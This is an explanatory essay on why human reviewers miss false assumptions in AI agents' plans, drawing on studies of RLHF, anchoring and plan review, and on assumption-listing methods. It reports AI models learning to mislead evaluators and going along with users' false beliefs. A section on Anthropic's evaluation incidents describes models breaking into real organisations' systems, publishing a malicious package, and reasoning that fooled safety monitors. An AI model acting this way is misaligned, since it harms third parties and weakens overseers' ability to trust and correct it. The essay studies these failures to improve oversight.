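As a simplified example, suppose raters compare two plans for the account deletion. One assumes that all customers log in. The other checks the interface traffic first, so it is longer and seems fussier. If 60% of the raters believe that all customers log in, and each rater prefers the plan that fits their belief, the flawed plan wins 60% of the comparisons and training favours it. Adding raters from the same population would not help, because it would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

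Flaws that the raters could see lowered the model's reward, so training made them rarer. The flaws that remain are disproportionately ones the raters didn't notice, and a reviewer who thinks as they did is likely to miss them too.

The best-known experiment on this risk is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Training on human feedback made models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. The models were far weaker than today's. The experiment also doesn't quite measure shared assumptions, because counting the wrong answers people accepted doesn't show whether they agreed with those answers or deferred to them.

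*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) later examined agreement with the user more closely, comparing ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer. The researchers added false beliefs to questions, along the lines of asking for the capital of France and suggesting that it was London. This raised the error rates of both kinds of model, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. More than half of that gap may be unrelated to agreement, because the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher on the unaltered questions. Training for warmth also differs from training on approval, though raters might plausibly reward warmth.

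Koopman and Zuccon found a related effect in models that had no extra training. The models generally judged more of the myths true when the user began with "I truly believe", and fewer when the user claimed to be sceptical. People who ask for a plan often reveal their beliefs in a similar way. A manager who writes "delete the inactive accounts, nobody has logged into them for a year" has supplied the false premise along with the task. If the agent goes along with it, the manager then reads the same premise in a well-organised plan, where it seems to have independent support.

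Even an agent that disagrees may not make its disagreement clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false claims in five languages and found that their pushback tended to be indirect and mixed with affirmation. A study with 300 people suggested that this ambiguity may leave the misconception uncorrected. The plans that Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged nearly 900 words, and in a plan a doubt about the login records might take up only one polite clause between the backup and the query.

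None of these experiments trained an agent on plan approvals, so nobody knows how much this mechanism contributes to false premises in practice. The risk would be most direct if a company trained its agent on plans that customers had accepted, as examples of good planning. The account deletion would then enter the training data as a success, unless somebody later connected the customers' complaints to the approval.

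### The same wrong source

An agent and a reviewer with different habits and training can still make the same mistake if they get their facts from the same place. For example, an internal page might say that all customers sign in through the website because it was written before the company had an API. The agent reads the page while researching the plan, and the reviewer read it in her first week at the company. If she looks the claim up, she will find the same page and take it as confirmation.

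Koopman and Zuccon showed how strongly a document can affect a model. They had a model write a short passage defending each myth, then supplied the passage as information for answering the question. The table gives the share of myths that each model judged true.

| Model | No passage | Passage defending the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% |
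| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

Three of the four models switched from correct to incorrect answers on many questions after reading a few bad paragraphs. The models could produce the correct information themselves. When they were instead given refutations of the myths that the models had written, GPT-4o judged only 8% of the myths true and the other three judged none true. Ordinary web passages mostly helped too, although the share of myths Gemini judged true rose from 8% to 10%. An agent that consults documents will often be more accurate than one that relies on memory, but it will also repeat errors from them that it wouldn't have made by itself. Llama 4's resistance to the bad paragraphs suggests that susceptibility to such errors varies a good deal between models.

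A tool's output can play the same role as a document. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and the user has to check whether the tests capture what the user wanted. An agent that misunderstands "inactive" might write a test to confirm that no account with a recent login is on the deletion list. The test would pass, and both the agent and the reviewer could rely on that result.

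#### The evaluations that were not sealed off

A false belief about the environment had serious consequences at Anthropic in 2026. The case shows how one wrong statement can mislead everyone who relies on it, although no person was reviewing a plan. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, and neither company knew.

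The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic's initial explanation was that the models had taken everything they reached to be part of the exercise. On that account, the staff and the models held the same false belief, and it came from the same source. A staff member reviewing a plan to attack a reachable machine would probably have considered the plan harmless, because the staff believed that every reachable machine was fictional.

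In a later assessment, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When the researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and made the evidence clearer, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped.

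The staff clearly held the false belief, but the models held it only partly. Anthropic now attributes much of the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Still, two organisations relied on a statement about the network that neither had properly checked. The assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and nobody noticed the open connection until July.

Two of Anthropic's follow-up tests are relevant to how a belief like this persists. In one, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, and were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The other found that some new monitors, which read a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

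### What only the reviewer knows

The agent and the reviewer also know different things, and this difference makes a human reviewer useful. A person who works at a company learns things that never get into the request, the files or the documentation, such as which customer has an unusual contract, which server is live despite its name, or which team ignores the official procedure.

People often express such knowledge only when they have something to react to. A researcher may not think to specify a decade until he sees a report on the wrong one. Wen, Dong and colleagues collected the conversations that three junior researchers had with a research agent over two weeks, and picked out those in which the person rewrote the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on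 scope, 37% a precise term and 33% a preference about the answer.

This is only indirect evidence about plan review. The researchers may not have known some of the missing terms until they read the agent's first answer. The sample of 203 conversations also leaves out the cases that matter most here, because a user who shared a false assumption with the agent would have been satisfied with the answer and had no reason to rewrite the question.

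A plan also has to put the difference where the reviewer can see it. If it proposes to delete "accounts with no login for 12 months", a colleague who maintains the programming interface can object. If it proposes to delete "inactive accounts", she may read the word in her own sense, as accounts that nobody uses in any way, and approve. She and the agent hold different assumptions, but the wording hides it. (This is one argument for having the agent write its assumptions down.)

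When the two visibly disagree, the reviewer is sometimes the one who is wrong. A manager who believes that playing classical music to infants raises their intelligence might reject a good nursery plan because it leaves the music out. Going by Koopman and Zuccon's figures, such false alarms could be fairly common in matters of popular psychology. People are more likely to have an advantage over the model on particular facts about their own work than on general knowledge, where the model was trained on more text than they have read.

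A reviewer should therefore be good at catching a plan that names the wrong server, misreads her request, or contradicts something she has seen for herself. She is likely to miss a false premise that she put into the request, learned from the same page as the agent, or shares with most people in her profession. The maintainer of the interface, for example, would immediately spot the problem with the 400 accounts, but she might easily approve a plan that got the company's billing wrong, because all she knows about billing comes from the same documentation the agent used.

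## How reading a plan shapes the reviewer's judgement

If a colleague asked the maintainer of the programming interface which accounts were safe to delete, she would probably warn them about the customers who connect through it. When she reviews a plan, she instead has to accept or reject an answer that the agent has already worked out. She may review it carefully without thinking of those customers, and approve a plan that rests on an assumption she didn't hold before she read it.

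### How a finished plan narrows the question

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete accounts that nobody uses, and the agent's plan is to query for accounts with no login for 12 months. A reviewer will naturally ask whether 12 months is long enough and whether the query leaves out test accounts. These are sensible questions, but a reviewer who asks only these is assuming that logins are the right way to measure use.

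Psychologists call the pull of a starting value anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations. A reviewer has much better reason to start from the "12 months" in a plan, because the agent has at least looked at the database.

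Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs that listed different asking prices for it. Agents who saw a higher asking price valued the house more highly, but few mentioned relying on it. If plan reviewers are similar, asking them afterwards whether the plan influenced them won't reveal much.

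Seeing an example can also limit the ideas people come up with, which researchers call design fixation. In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup and told them not to use straws or mouthpieces. Students who saw an example cup with both used these forbidden features more often than students who saw no example. A reviewer who edits a plan is in a similar position because she starts from the agent's steps and may keep a feature she would never have chosen herself.

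The things a plan leaves out are perhaps the most worrying. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people got a version with several major causes removed. They should have added the share for those causes to the category for all other problems, but they added only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A plan that lists a backup, a query, a warning and a deletion could well have a similar effect, making a reviewer feel that it covers everything important.

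The people in these studies were estimating numbers or producing designs, not reviewing an agent's plan, so applying the findings to plan review is an inference. A plan can also help a reviewer by reminding her of something she would have forgotten, such as checking the interface traffic, but only if the agent included it.

### Six plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides more direct evidence on how people judge plans. In the experiment, 248 people recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. About half the participants could edit the plan. Both among them and among those who could not, about half could check and correct each action, while the rest let the assistant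 run by itself.

Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. For each plan, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The researchers also scored each plan's quality from 1 to 5. In the table, the trust figures come from the two groups that could not edit plans, and the outcomes come from the group that could not change anything.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted it | Correct outcome | Quality without editing | Quality with editing |
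|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades in one main step | 80–89% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 78% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | A last step that no tool could carry out | 90–97% | 44% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms | None | 94–97% | 95% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Return flights | None | 84–87% | 98% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
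| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit a flawed plan trusted it. Averaged over the tasks, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. The difference between those two shares measures discrimination, the ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones, and here it was zero.

The question was about the outcome, however, and a flawed plan sometimes worked anyway. The credit card plan led to a correct result in 78% of unattended runs, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound but nearly always failed, because the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants' trust was still a poor guide to outcomes. In the group that could change nothing, 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked,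 and 87% trusted the flight plan, which almost always worked.

#### What editing changed

He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would be like debugging a program and make people more critical of that plan. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. But editing didn't make their trust better calibrated, and average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. The true fall may have been slightly larger, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

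The currency plan needed one step split into two so that the assistant would make both trades. When people had the chance to fix it, the share of correct outcomes did rise, from zero to between 10% and 13%, but most of them still got a wrong result.

Editing made all three sound plans worse. When nobody checked the individual actions, editing lowered the share of correct outcomes for the alarm task from 95% to 75%. Overall, participants used the delete-step button 394 times, the add-step button 183 times and the split-step button 126 times. Some of the damage may have come from deleting steps that looked redundant, which is easy to do, but the published counts don't show which deletions did harm. Editing also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the worse results.

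#### What kind of flaws they missed

The currency flaw broke a rule that participants learned in the experiment's tutorial. The assistant turns each main step into a single action, so a step with two trades loses one of them. A participant who missed the flaw may have forgotten the rule or not checked the plan against it. Neither mistake is much like believing that all customers log in.

The repair plan had a similar problem. Its last step was to send the user the booking details, but the assistant had no tool for that. In the published example run, it submitted the repair request a second time instead. A step that tells the customer the reservation number would look like good service to anyone who didn't have the list of tools in mind.

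The credit card plan is the closest example of a shared assumption. The user had given only the last five digits of the card, and the assistant planned as if those were enough to identify it. People who see their own cards listed by the last few digits might well think the same. The study shows that participants missed flaws, but nobody asked them what they believed about card numbers, so we can't conclude that they shared the assistant's beliefs.

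Another drawback of the design is that all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier than the tasks for the three sound plans. If risk affects how much people trust a plan, the comparison between flawed and sound plans mixes the two effects. In this study, people who saw more risk tended to trust less, so the higher risk should, if anything, have made the flawed plans easier to distrust.

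GPT-3.5-turbo is also very old, and current agents would probably avoid at least the first of these mistakes. People are less likely to have become much better at telling good plans from bad ones, because newer models write plans that look at least as convincing. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but added that a couple clearly needed another look.

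### Revising a plan and trusting it more

Suppose the reviewer of the account deletion plan asks the agent to extend the period to 18 months and leave out test accounts. The second version reflects her comments, so she may feel that she has reviewed the plan properly, although it still counts logins.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which 30 people judged plans for a puzzle where a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional solver and were always correct. The others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong. In one version, participants could have GPT-4o rewrite its plan from whichever of two lines they chose.

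After refining a plan, participants rated their trust in the planner at 4.45 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without refinement. They also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 rather than 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself on a second attempt, and so looked at the new version less critically.

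That is plausible, but the two conditions differed in other ways. Participants who used the ordinary version gave the 3.85 rating just after learning whether its plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. Those who refined a plan gave their second rating without being told whether it was right. The two ratings had been much closer before these steps, at 4.12 and 3.97, so much of the later gap could come from participants in one condition learning that the plan was wrong. Participants also accepted or rejected the original plan in one condition and the rewritten plan in the other. The study therefore raises the possibility that refining a plan increases trust without improving judgement, but a larger experiment would be needed to establish this.

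In another version, participants saw an explanation before deciding whether to accept the plan, which significantly raised their score, to 1.76 out of 2. The explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, which step had failed, so it is surprising that they still got 12% of the decisions wrong. The result is weak evidence about explanations in real reviews, because an agent that could detect that its plan was wrong would presumably have written a different one.

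Participants in the puzzle could see the starting position, the goal and the robot's moves on the screen, so they had everything they needed to work out whether a plan would succeed. No false belief about customers or databases could have misled them. People can therefore accept many bad plans without sharing any assumption about the outside world.

### When the plan stands in for the work

An approved plan also affects how people judge the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. When reviewing finished work, five developers relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One reported looking at the plan and objecting to anything that seemed wrong, but not caring what the agent did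 in between.

Relying on the plan to review the agent's work is risky if the agent departs from the plan, but also if it follows the plan exactly, because a false assumption missed in the first review then gets through the second. A developer who compares the account deletion with the plan will find that the agent deleted the 6,000 accounts the plan called for, and this will seem to confirm that the deletion was correct. Five people in an interview study can't show how common this habit is, but the interviews explain its appeal. Agents produce a lot of code, and reading a plan takes far less time than reading all the code.

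The interviews also show that an agent's plan is often partly the developer's work. Some developers told the agent which approach was correct, and one wrote the central piece of code and had the agent build the rest around it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as a form of oversight, and it probably prevents many misunderstandings. But if the developer's approach rests on a false assumption, so will the plan, and the developer is unlikely to object to that assumption later.

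Others questioned the agent about its plan. One developer gave the example of asking why a design needed two classes (units of code). This is good practice and might easily expose a bad decision, but the question is about something in the plan. It is harder to ask why the plan has no step for customers who connect through the interface, because nothing in the plan reminds the reviewer of them.

### Shared belief, deference or inattention

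Each of these studies found people accepting things they should have questioned, but they differ in how much they reveal about the reason.

The clearest example of deference comes from the interviews. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reported reading every line and thinking the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. This developer was paying attention, and is unlikely to have shared the agent's assumptions about a language they had just started using. Another developer described having to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar software library.

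The best evidence of inattention concerns permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they skim requests, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not intending to read any of it. People may underreport these habits, so the true figures could well be higher. But Anthropic's figures suggest that plans get more attention than permission requests do.

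Salerno and colleagues also found that 42.1% of respondents sometimes skip an agent's displayed reasoning or stop reading it early because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. This finding is probably a better guide to how people review plans than the permission figures, since displayed reasoning and plans are both long texts that describe an agent's intended actions. It suggests that some reviewers approve plans without reading them to the end.

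The results from He and colleagues are harder to interpret. The researchers think people trusted the plans because the plans were plausible and well organised, which would be deference, and some participants' comments support this. But participants got a bonus of only five pence for each good plan, and a bored participant might have answered yes to everything. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, so most of the rest were presumably following the instructions, though they may not have studied every step.

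The trip to Japan raises the same problem. Participants who could check each action had all the information they needed to notice that the itinerary didn't match the request. They did better than those who had to let the assistant run, but the outcome was still correct in only 22% to 23% of cases. They might not have compared the itinerary with the request, or they might have assumed that the assistant had already done so.

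There is reasonable evidence that reviewers sometimes defer to the agent and sometimes don't look at the plan. None of these studies provides direct evidence that reviewers miss flaws because they share the agent's assumptions, but they don't rule it out either. The researchers asked about trust, habits and decisions, and none recorded what reviewers believed about the task before reading the plan.

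### A test that separates the reasons

An experiment could record those beliefs. Researchers would randomly divide 200 people who work with the company's systems into two groups of 100 and show both groups the request to delete inactive accounts. The first group would answer a question such as "Which accounts would be safe to delete?" before seeing the plan. The second group would go straight to the plan. Everyone would then accept or reject it.

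The question has to be open, because asking whether interface customers log in would reveal the flaw, and the researchers would learn nothing about what reviewers think of unprompted. The second group is necessary because even an open question might change the review. Someone who has just written "not the interface customers" will be more likely to notice that the plan ignores them. The question could therefore be useful to reviewers, but it makes the first group a poor guide to ordinary reviews.

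Suppose 50 people in the first group say accounts without logins are safe to delete, and 80 people in the second group approve the plan. Because the groups are random, about 50 people in the second group would also have given that answer. Even if all 50 approved the plan, the other 30 approved one that conflicted with what they would have said before reading it. In general, if a share *s* of reviewers would state the false assumption before reading and a share *m* approve the flawed plan, at least *m* − *s* approve it for some other reason.

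To sort those 30, the researchers could ask the second group two questions after the decision. The first would be how the plan chooses the accounts to delete, to show whether the reviewer took this in. The second would be the same open question that the first group answered beforehand. With invented numbers, the 80 approvals might break down as follows.

| Reason for approving | Reviewers | Evidence |
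|---|---|---|
| Held the assumption before reading | 50 | The first group's answers |
| Took the assumption from the plan | 15 | 65 in the second group state it after reading, compared with 50 in the first group before reading |
| Deferred | 10 | They can say how the plan selects accounts, but still name the interface customers as ones to keep |
| Did not look | 5 | They name the interface customers and can't say how the plan selects accounts |

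The 15 people in the second row are the ones we would expect from the anchoring experiments. They share the plan's assumption when they approve it, so theirs is by definition a shared-assumption error, but they got the assumption from reading the plan. Asking them before they read it might have prevented their error, and that of the people who deferred, but not that of the 50 in the first row.

The categories overlap a little. A reviewer who believes that all customers log in might also have skipped the plan. It makes sense to count her in the first row, because reading the plan would not have changed her mind. The count in the second row may also be too high, since people who have just approved a plan might repeat its answer to seem consistent.

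Another difficulty is that a person's first answer doesn't include everything she knows. The maintainer of the interface might write "accounts with no login" because she is in a hurry, then remember her users a minute later. The researchers could therefore ask directly, at the end, whether customers who use the interface log in. Someone who answers correctly then already had the knowledge, and a better question at the start might have brought it out.

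The experiment would also need sound plans, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A version of the flawed plan with a second, more visible mistake, such as a command aimed at the wrong server, would help. If a reviewer catches the wrong server and approves the rest, she was evidently reading, so inattention probably doesn't explain why she missed the problem with the logins.

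*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has already used parts of this design. An AI model generated plans for five writing tasks in advance, and for three of the tasks the prompt told it to include one plausible error. The errors were of different types and appeared in different tasks, so the study could not compare how people handled each type. Putting the visible mistake and the false assumption into versions of the same plan would avoid that problem.

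*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured overreliance by comparing participants' scores with and without a model. In one task, participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon, and the model defended an incorrect ranking with arguments such as that matches are crucial there because oxygen is limited. A change in score shows that the model influenced people, but a participant who already thought matches were useful on the moon would keep the same wrong answer, and the measure would record no influence. To find participants who already shared the model's mistake, the researchers would have to look at the answers as well as the scores.

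Finding the right participants would be the hardest part of a realistic experiment. People recruited online can judge currency trades and moon landings, but they don't know a particular company's customers. The experiment would need employees to review plans for systems they work on, and the plans would need to contain false assumptions that only some of those employees hold.

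## Writing the plan's assumptions down

A reviewer who is given a plan to delete every account with no login for 12 months has to work out what must be true for that to be a good idea. The agent could do some of this work by writing its assumptions next to the steps. Planners and intelligence analysts used this technique long before AI agents existed, and several new tools have a language model do it. It takes little effort, but in the most relevant experiment so far, people who could see a list of the agent's assumptions caught no more errors than people who couldn't.

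### From steps to assumptions

For each step, the planner writes down what must be true for the step to do its job. The planner then supposes each assumption is false, one at a time, to find the ones the plan depends on. For those, the planner adds the evidence and a sign that would show the assumption has failed. Part of the result for the account deletion might look like this.

| Step | Assumption | Load-bearing? | Evidence | Sign that it is false |
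|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | The copy takes about an hour | No | | |
| Select | The login records for the past 12 months are complete | Yes | Monthly totals show no gaps | A month with far fewer logins than its neighbours |
| Select | Anyone who uses the service logs in | Yes | None | Recent traffic from an account with no login |
| Warn | Owners read messages sent to the listed address | Only if the selection is wrong | None | Messages that bounce |

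The most useful entry is the "None" in the third row, because it lets even a reviewer who is sure that customers log in see that nobody has checked.

The last row shows a weakness of testing assumptions one at a time. If nobody reads the warnings, the plan still deletes only unused accounts, provided the selection is right. The warnings matter only when something else has failed, so the assumption that someone reads them looks unimportant when tested alone. It makes sense to treat the assumptions behind a safeguard as load-bearing too.

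Evidence should be something the reviewer can open and read, since an agent's assurance that the records are complete is just another assumption. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recommends attaching assumptions to the claims they support, and noting with each test result which behaviour the test covers and which it doesn't. He also advises recording the critical assumptions rather than every background belief. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, but the advice is reasonable, because a reviewer who has to read 80 assumptions will probably skim them.

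### Assumption-based planning

The method comes from military planning. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research institute, while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). The Army had been extrapolating current trends to a likely future, which works poorly when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Cold War. The researchers started instead from the assumptions behind the Army's existing plans and asked which could fail.

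They count an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-based planning*, a later book on the method, uses the term "load-bearing". After identifying the important assumptions, planners work out which ones events could overturn within the planning period. They then define three things:

- *Signposts* are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. For the account deletion, one would be a request through the programming interface from an account on the list.
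- *Shaping actions* try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. The company could require interface customers to log in once a year.
- *Hedging actions* prepare for an assumption's failure. The company could suspend the accounts for a month before deleting them.

The hedge is probably the most valuable of these for the account deletion, because it would limit the harm from almost any mistake in the selection, including one nobody thought of. The 400 customers' software would still stop working, but they could complain and get their accounts back.

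The method should be easier to use on an agent's plan than on a 30-year army plan, because a company can check some of the plan's assumptions today, such as whether accounts without logins have any traffic. The Army couldn't look up what the world would be like in 2020.

In his book, Dewar tells planners to look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, which keeps the list short. But a shared assumption doesn't look vulnerable to either the agent or the reviewer, so both would leave it off. For steps that are hard to undo, it is safer to ask for evidence for every load-bearing assumption, however obvious it seems.

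According to RAND's summary of the book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar and colleagues at RAND warned in 1993 that even an organisation that writes its assumptions down will have unstated ones. They looked for these by reading documents, interviewing people and watching how the organisation worked, rather than relying on the planners' own list.

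There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues said that nothing done in the short term could prove it, and that following one plan for years wouldn't either without a competing plan to compare it with. They proposed judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, and by that measure they called theirs a success. This is a weak test because planners can find an exercise useful and still miss the assumption that makes the plan fail.

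### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a similar technique called the key assumptions check. It is one of several structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. American agencies greatly expanded their use of these techniques after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* defines the check as a systematic effort to make explicit and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning. In the version described in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions and sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

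Another online guide, also called *Key Assumptions Check*, applies the technique to the search for a sniper near Washington. The working description was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. This description contains five separate assumptions, and some look weak. A credible witness reported the van, for example, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue car.

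The example shows how a description that sounds like one fact can contain several guesses, but whoever wrote the example already knew the answer. Analysts at the time had a witness, so they might well have marked the van as supported. The reviewer of the account deletion could make the same mistake by marking "anyone who uses the service logs in" as supported and citing the outdated internal page.

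Few studies have tested any of these techniques. Artner and colleagues interviewed intelligence staff in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few relevant studies they found had mixed results, and none tested the key assumptions check by itself. Those that looked at appointing a devil's advocate, a person who argues against the favoured view, found that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in what they already believed. Dhami et al. (2019), who randomly assigned 50 analysts to use a different structured technique or not, also noted how little evidence there was on whether such techniques work.

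Artner and colleagues also compared a small sample of intelligence publications. The ones that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, but analysts who have time for a structured technique may be more thorough anyway. An assumptions check also often leaves no trace in the finished publication, so it is hard to know which analysts did one.

### Having a model list its own assumptions

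*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) automates the first step of the procedure for code. It defines an implicit assumption as one that the request doesn't state but the code behaves as if it were true, when an alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. For example, a model asked for a login system might store passwords using MD5, an outdated and insecure method, although the request doesn't mention storage.

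Once the code exists, AssumptionMiner prompts a model to find every design decision that the request did not require and to name a realistic alternative to each. The model then records each decision with a description, a reason, the alternatives, a severity rating and one of six categories.

| Category | Example of a decision | Share of tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Whether a list may be empty | 86% |
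| Error policy | Whether to report a failure or return nothing | 81% |
| Performance | Which algorithm to use | 76% |
| Data format | Whether to return an item or its position | 75% |
| Persistence | Whether to keep data in memory or in a database | 4% |
| Security | How to store passwords | 3% |

The mistake in the account deletion doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. They come from samples of short programs, and Wu doesn't claim that they cover other settings. They are about how to build something, whereas "inactive means no login" is about what the company wants, and "anyone who uses the service logs in" is about how its customers behave. So after listing the agent's decisions, someone still has to ask which assumptions about the world each one depends on.

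#### How many assumptions it finds

Wu tested the tool on 180 tasks against reference lists containing 676 assumptions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reference assumptions that a model found with the share of its own entries that matched one. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 when an entry only had to match the category of a reference assumption, but 0.66 when it had to describe the same decision. Extracting decisions from code comments scored 0.23 when only the category had to match.

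Some of the models' errors were omissions and others were false claims. One model missed that a program kept its list of users only in memory, and another claimed that login tokens expired after an hour when the code had no expiry. The false claim would probably do more harm in a review, because the reviewer would believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Even the stricter score may be too generous, because a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote the reference lists. Two developers checked 111 of the entries and agreed that 110 were genuine assumptions, so the entries seem sound. But the lists leave out any assumption that GPT-4o did not recognise, and other models lose no marks for missing it. These omissions could include beliefs that every language model takes for granted.

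#### Changing one assumption

A developer who disagrees with an assumption can change it, and AssumptionMiner then rewrites only the code it has linked to that assumption. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite), these revisions averaged 0.24, compared with 0.31 when a model was asked to edit the whole program and 0.55 when it generated the program again from scratch. Small changes are easier to review, but only 83% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Wu did not test whether the programs that compiled did what the developer wanted.

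Most of the failures happened because changing one assumption invalidated code that depended on another. Plans have the same problem. Suppose the reviewer changes the definition of "inactive" so that traffic through the interface counts as activity. The query has to change, and so does the warning message if it tells owners they are losing their accounts because they haven't logged in.

#### An assumption ledger

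*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics calculations that records these dependencies as it works. Before deriving anything, the main model must write down its interpretation of the problem, including its definitions, its conventions and the conditions under which its results should hold. If the problem has more than one reasonable interpretation, the model must record which one it chose. These entries go into a ledger, and later steps list the entries they depend on. When the model replaces an entry, the old one stays visible, and the model must redo the work that relied on it.

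A ledger for the account deletion might begin with the entry "inactive means no login for 12 months". The selection, warning and deletion steps would cite it, but the backup step would not. The reviewer could then see that three of the four steps depend on one reading of "inactive", which is not obvious from the plan.

Separate models check the ledger, with instructions to look for assumptions that the main model relied on but didn't record. Morgensztern and colleagues say that in their experience the system is better than ordinary chat tools at finding errors in a problem statement, but they give no measurements comparing the two. They also admit that the system may not recognise that it has made a choice.

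### Asking before planning

An agent can also ask the user what they meant before it writes the plan. Several research systems do this for code, and Wu's survey shows that they decide what to ask in very different ways. ClarifyGPT checks whether programs written from the same request are consistent, and asks about the request if it seems ambiguous. ClarifyCoder trains a model to prefer asking over answering. TiCoder generates tests and has the user confirm or reject them. Without such help, models tend not to ask. In tests with HumanEvalComm, a set of programming problems with missing or contradictory requirements, they usually just wrote the code.

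A consistency check would probably not help with the account deletion. If every version of the query counts logins, the versions agree and the request looks clear. A test for the user to confirm would have a similar weakness, because "An account with no login for 400 days goes on the list" will look right to a user who believes all customers log in.

Wu argues that questions asked in advance are hypothetical because they concern what might matter, not what the model later decided. In a preliminary trial on 30 tasks, questions that a model said it would ask before coding scored 0.37 for matching the reference assumptions, compared with 0.59 for AssumptionMiner's prompt. But the comparison favours AssumptionMiner because GPT-4o wrote the reference lists with the same prompt.

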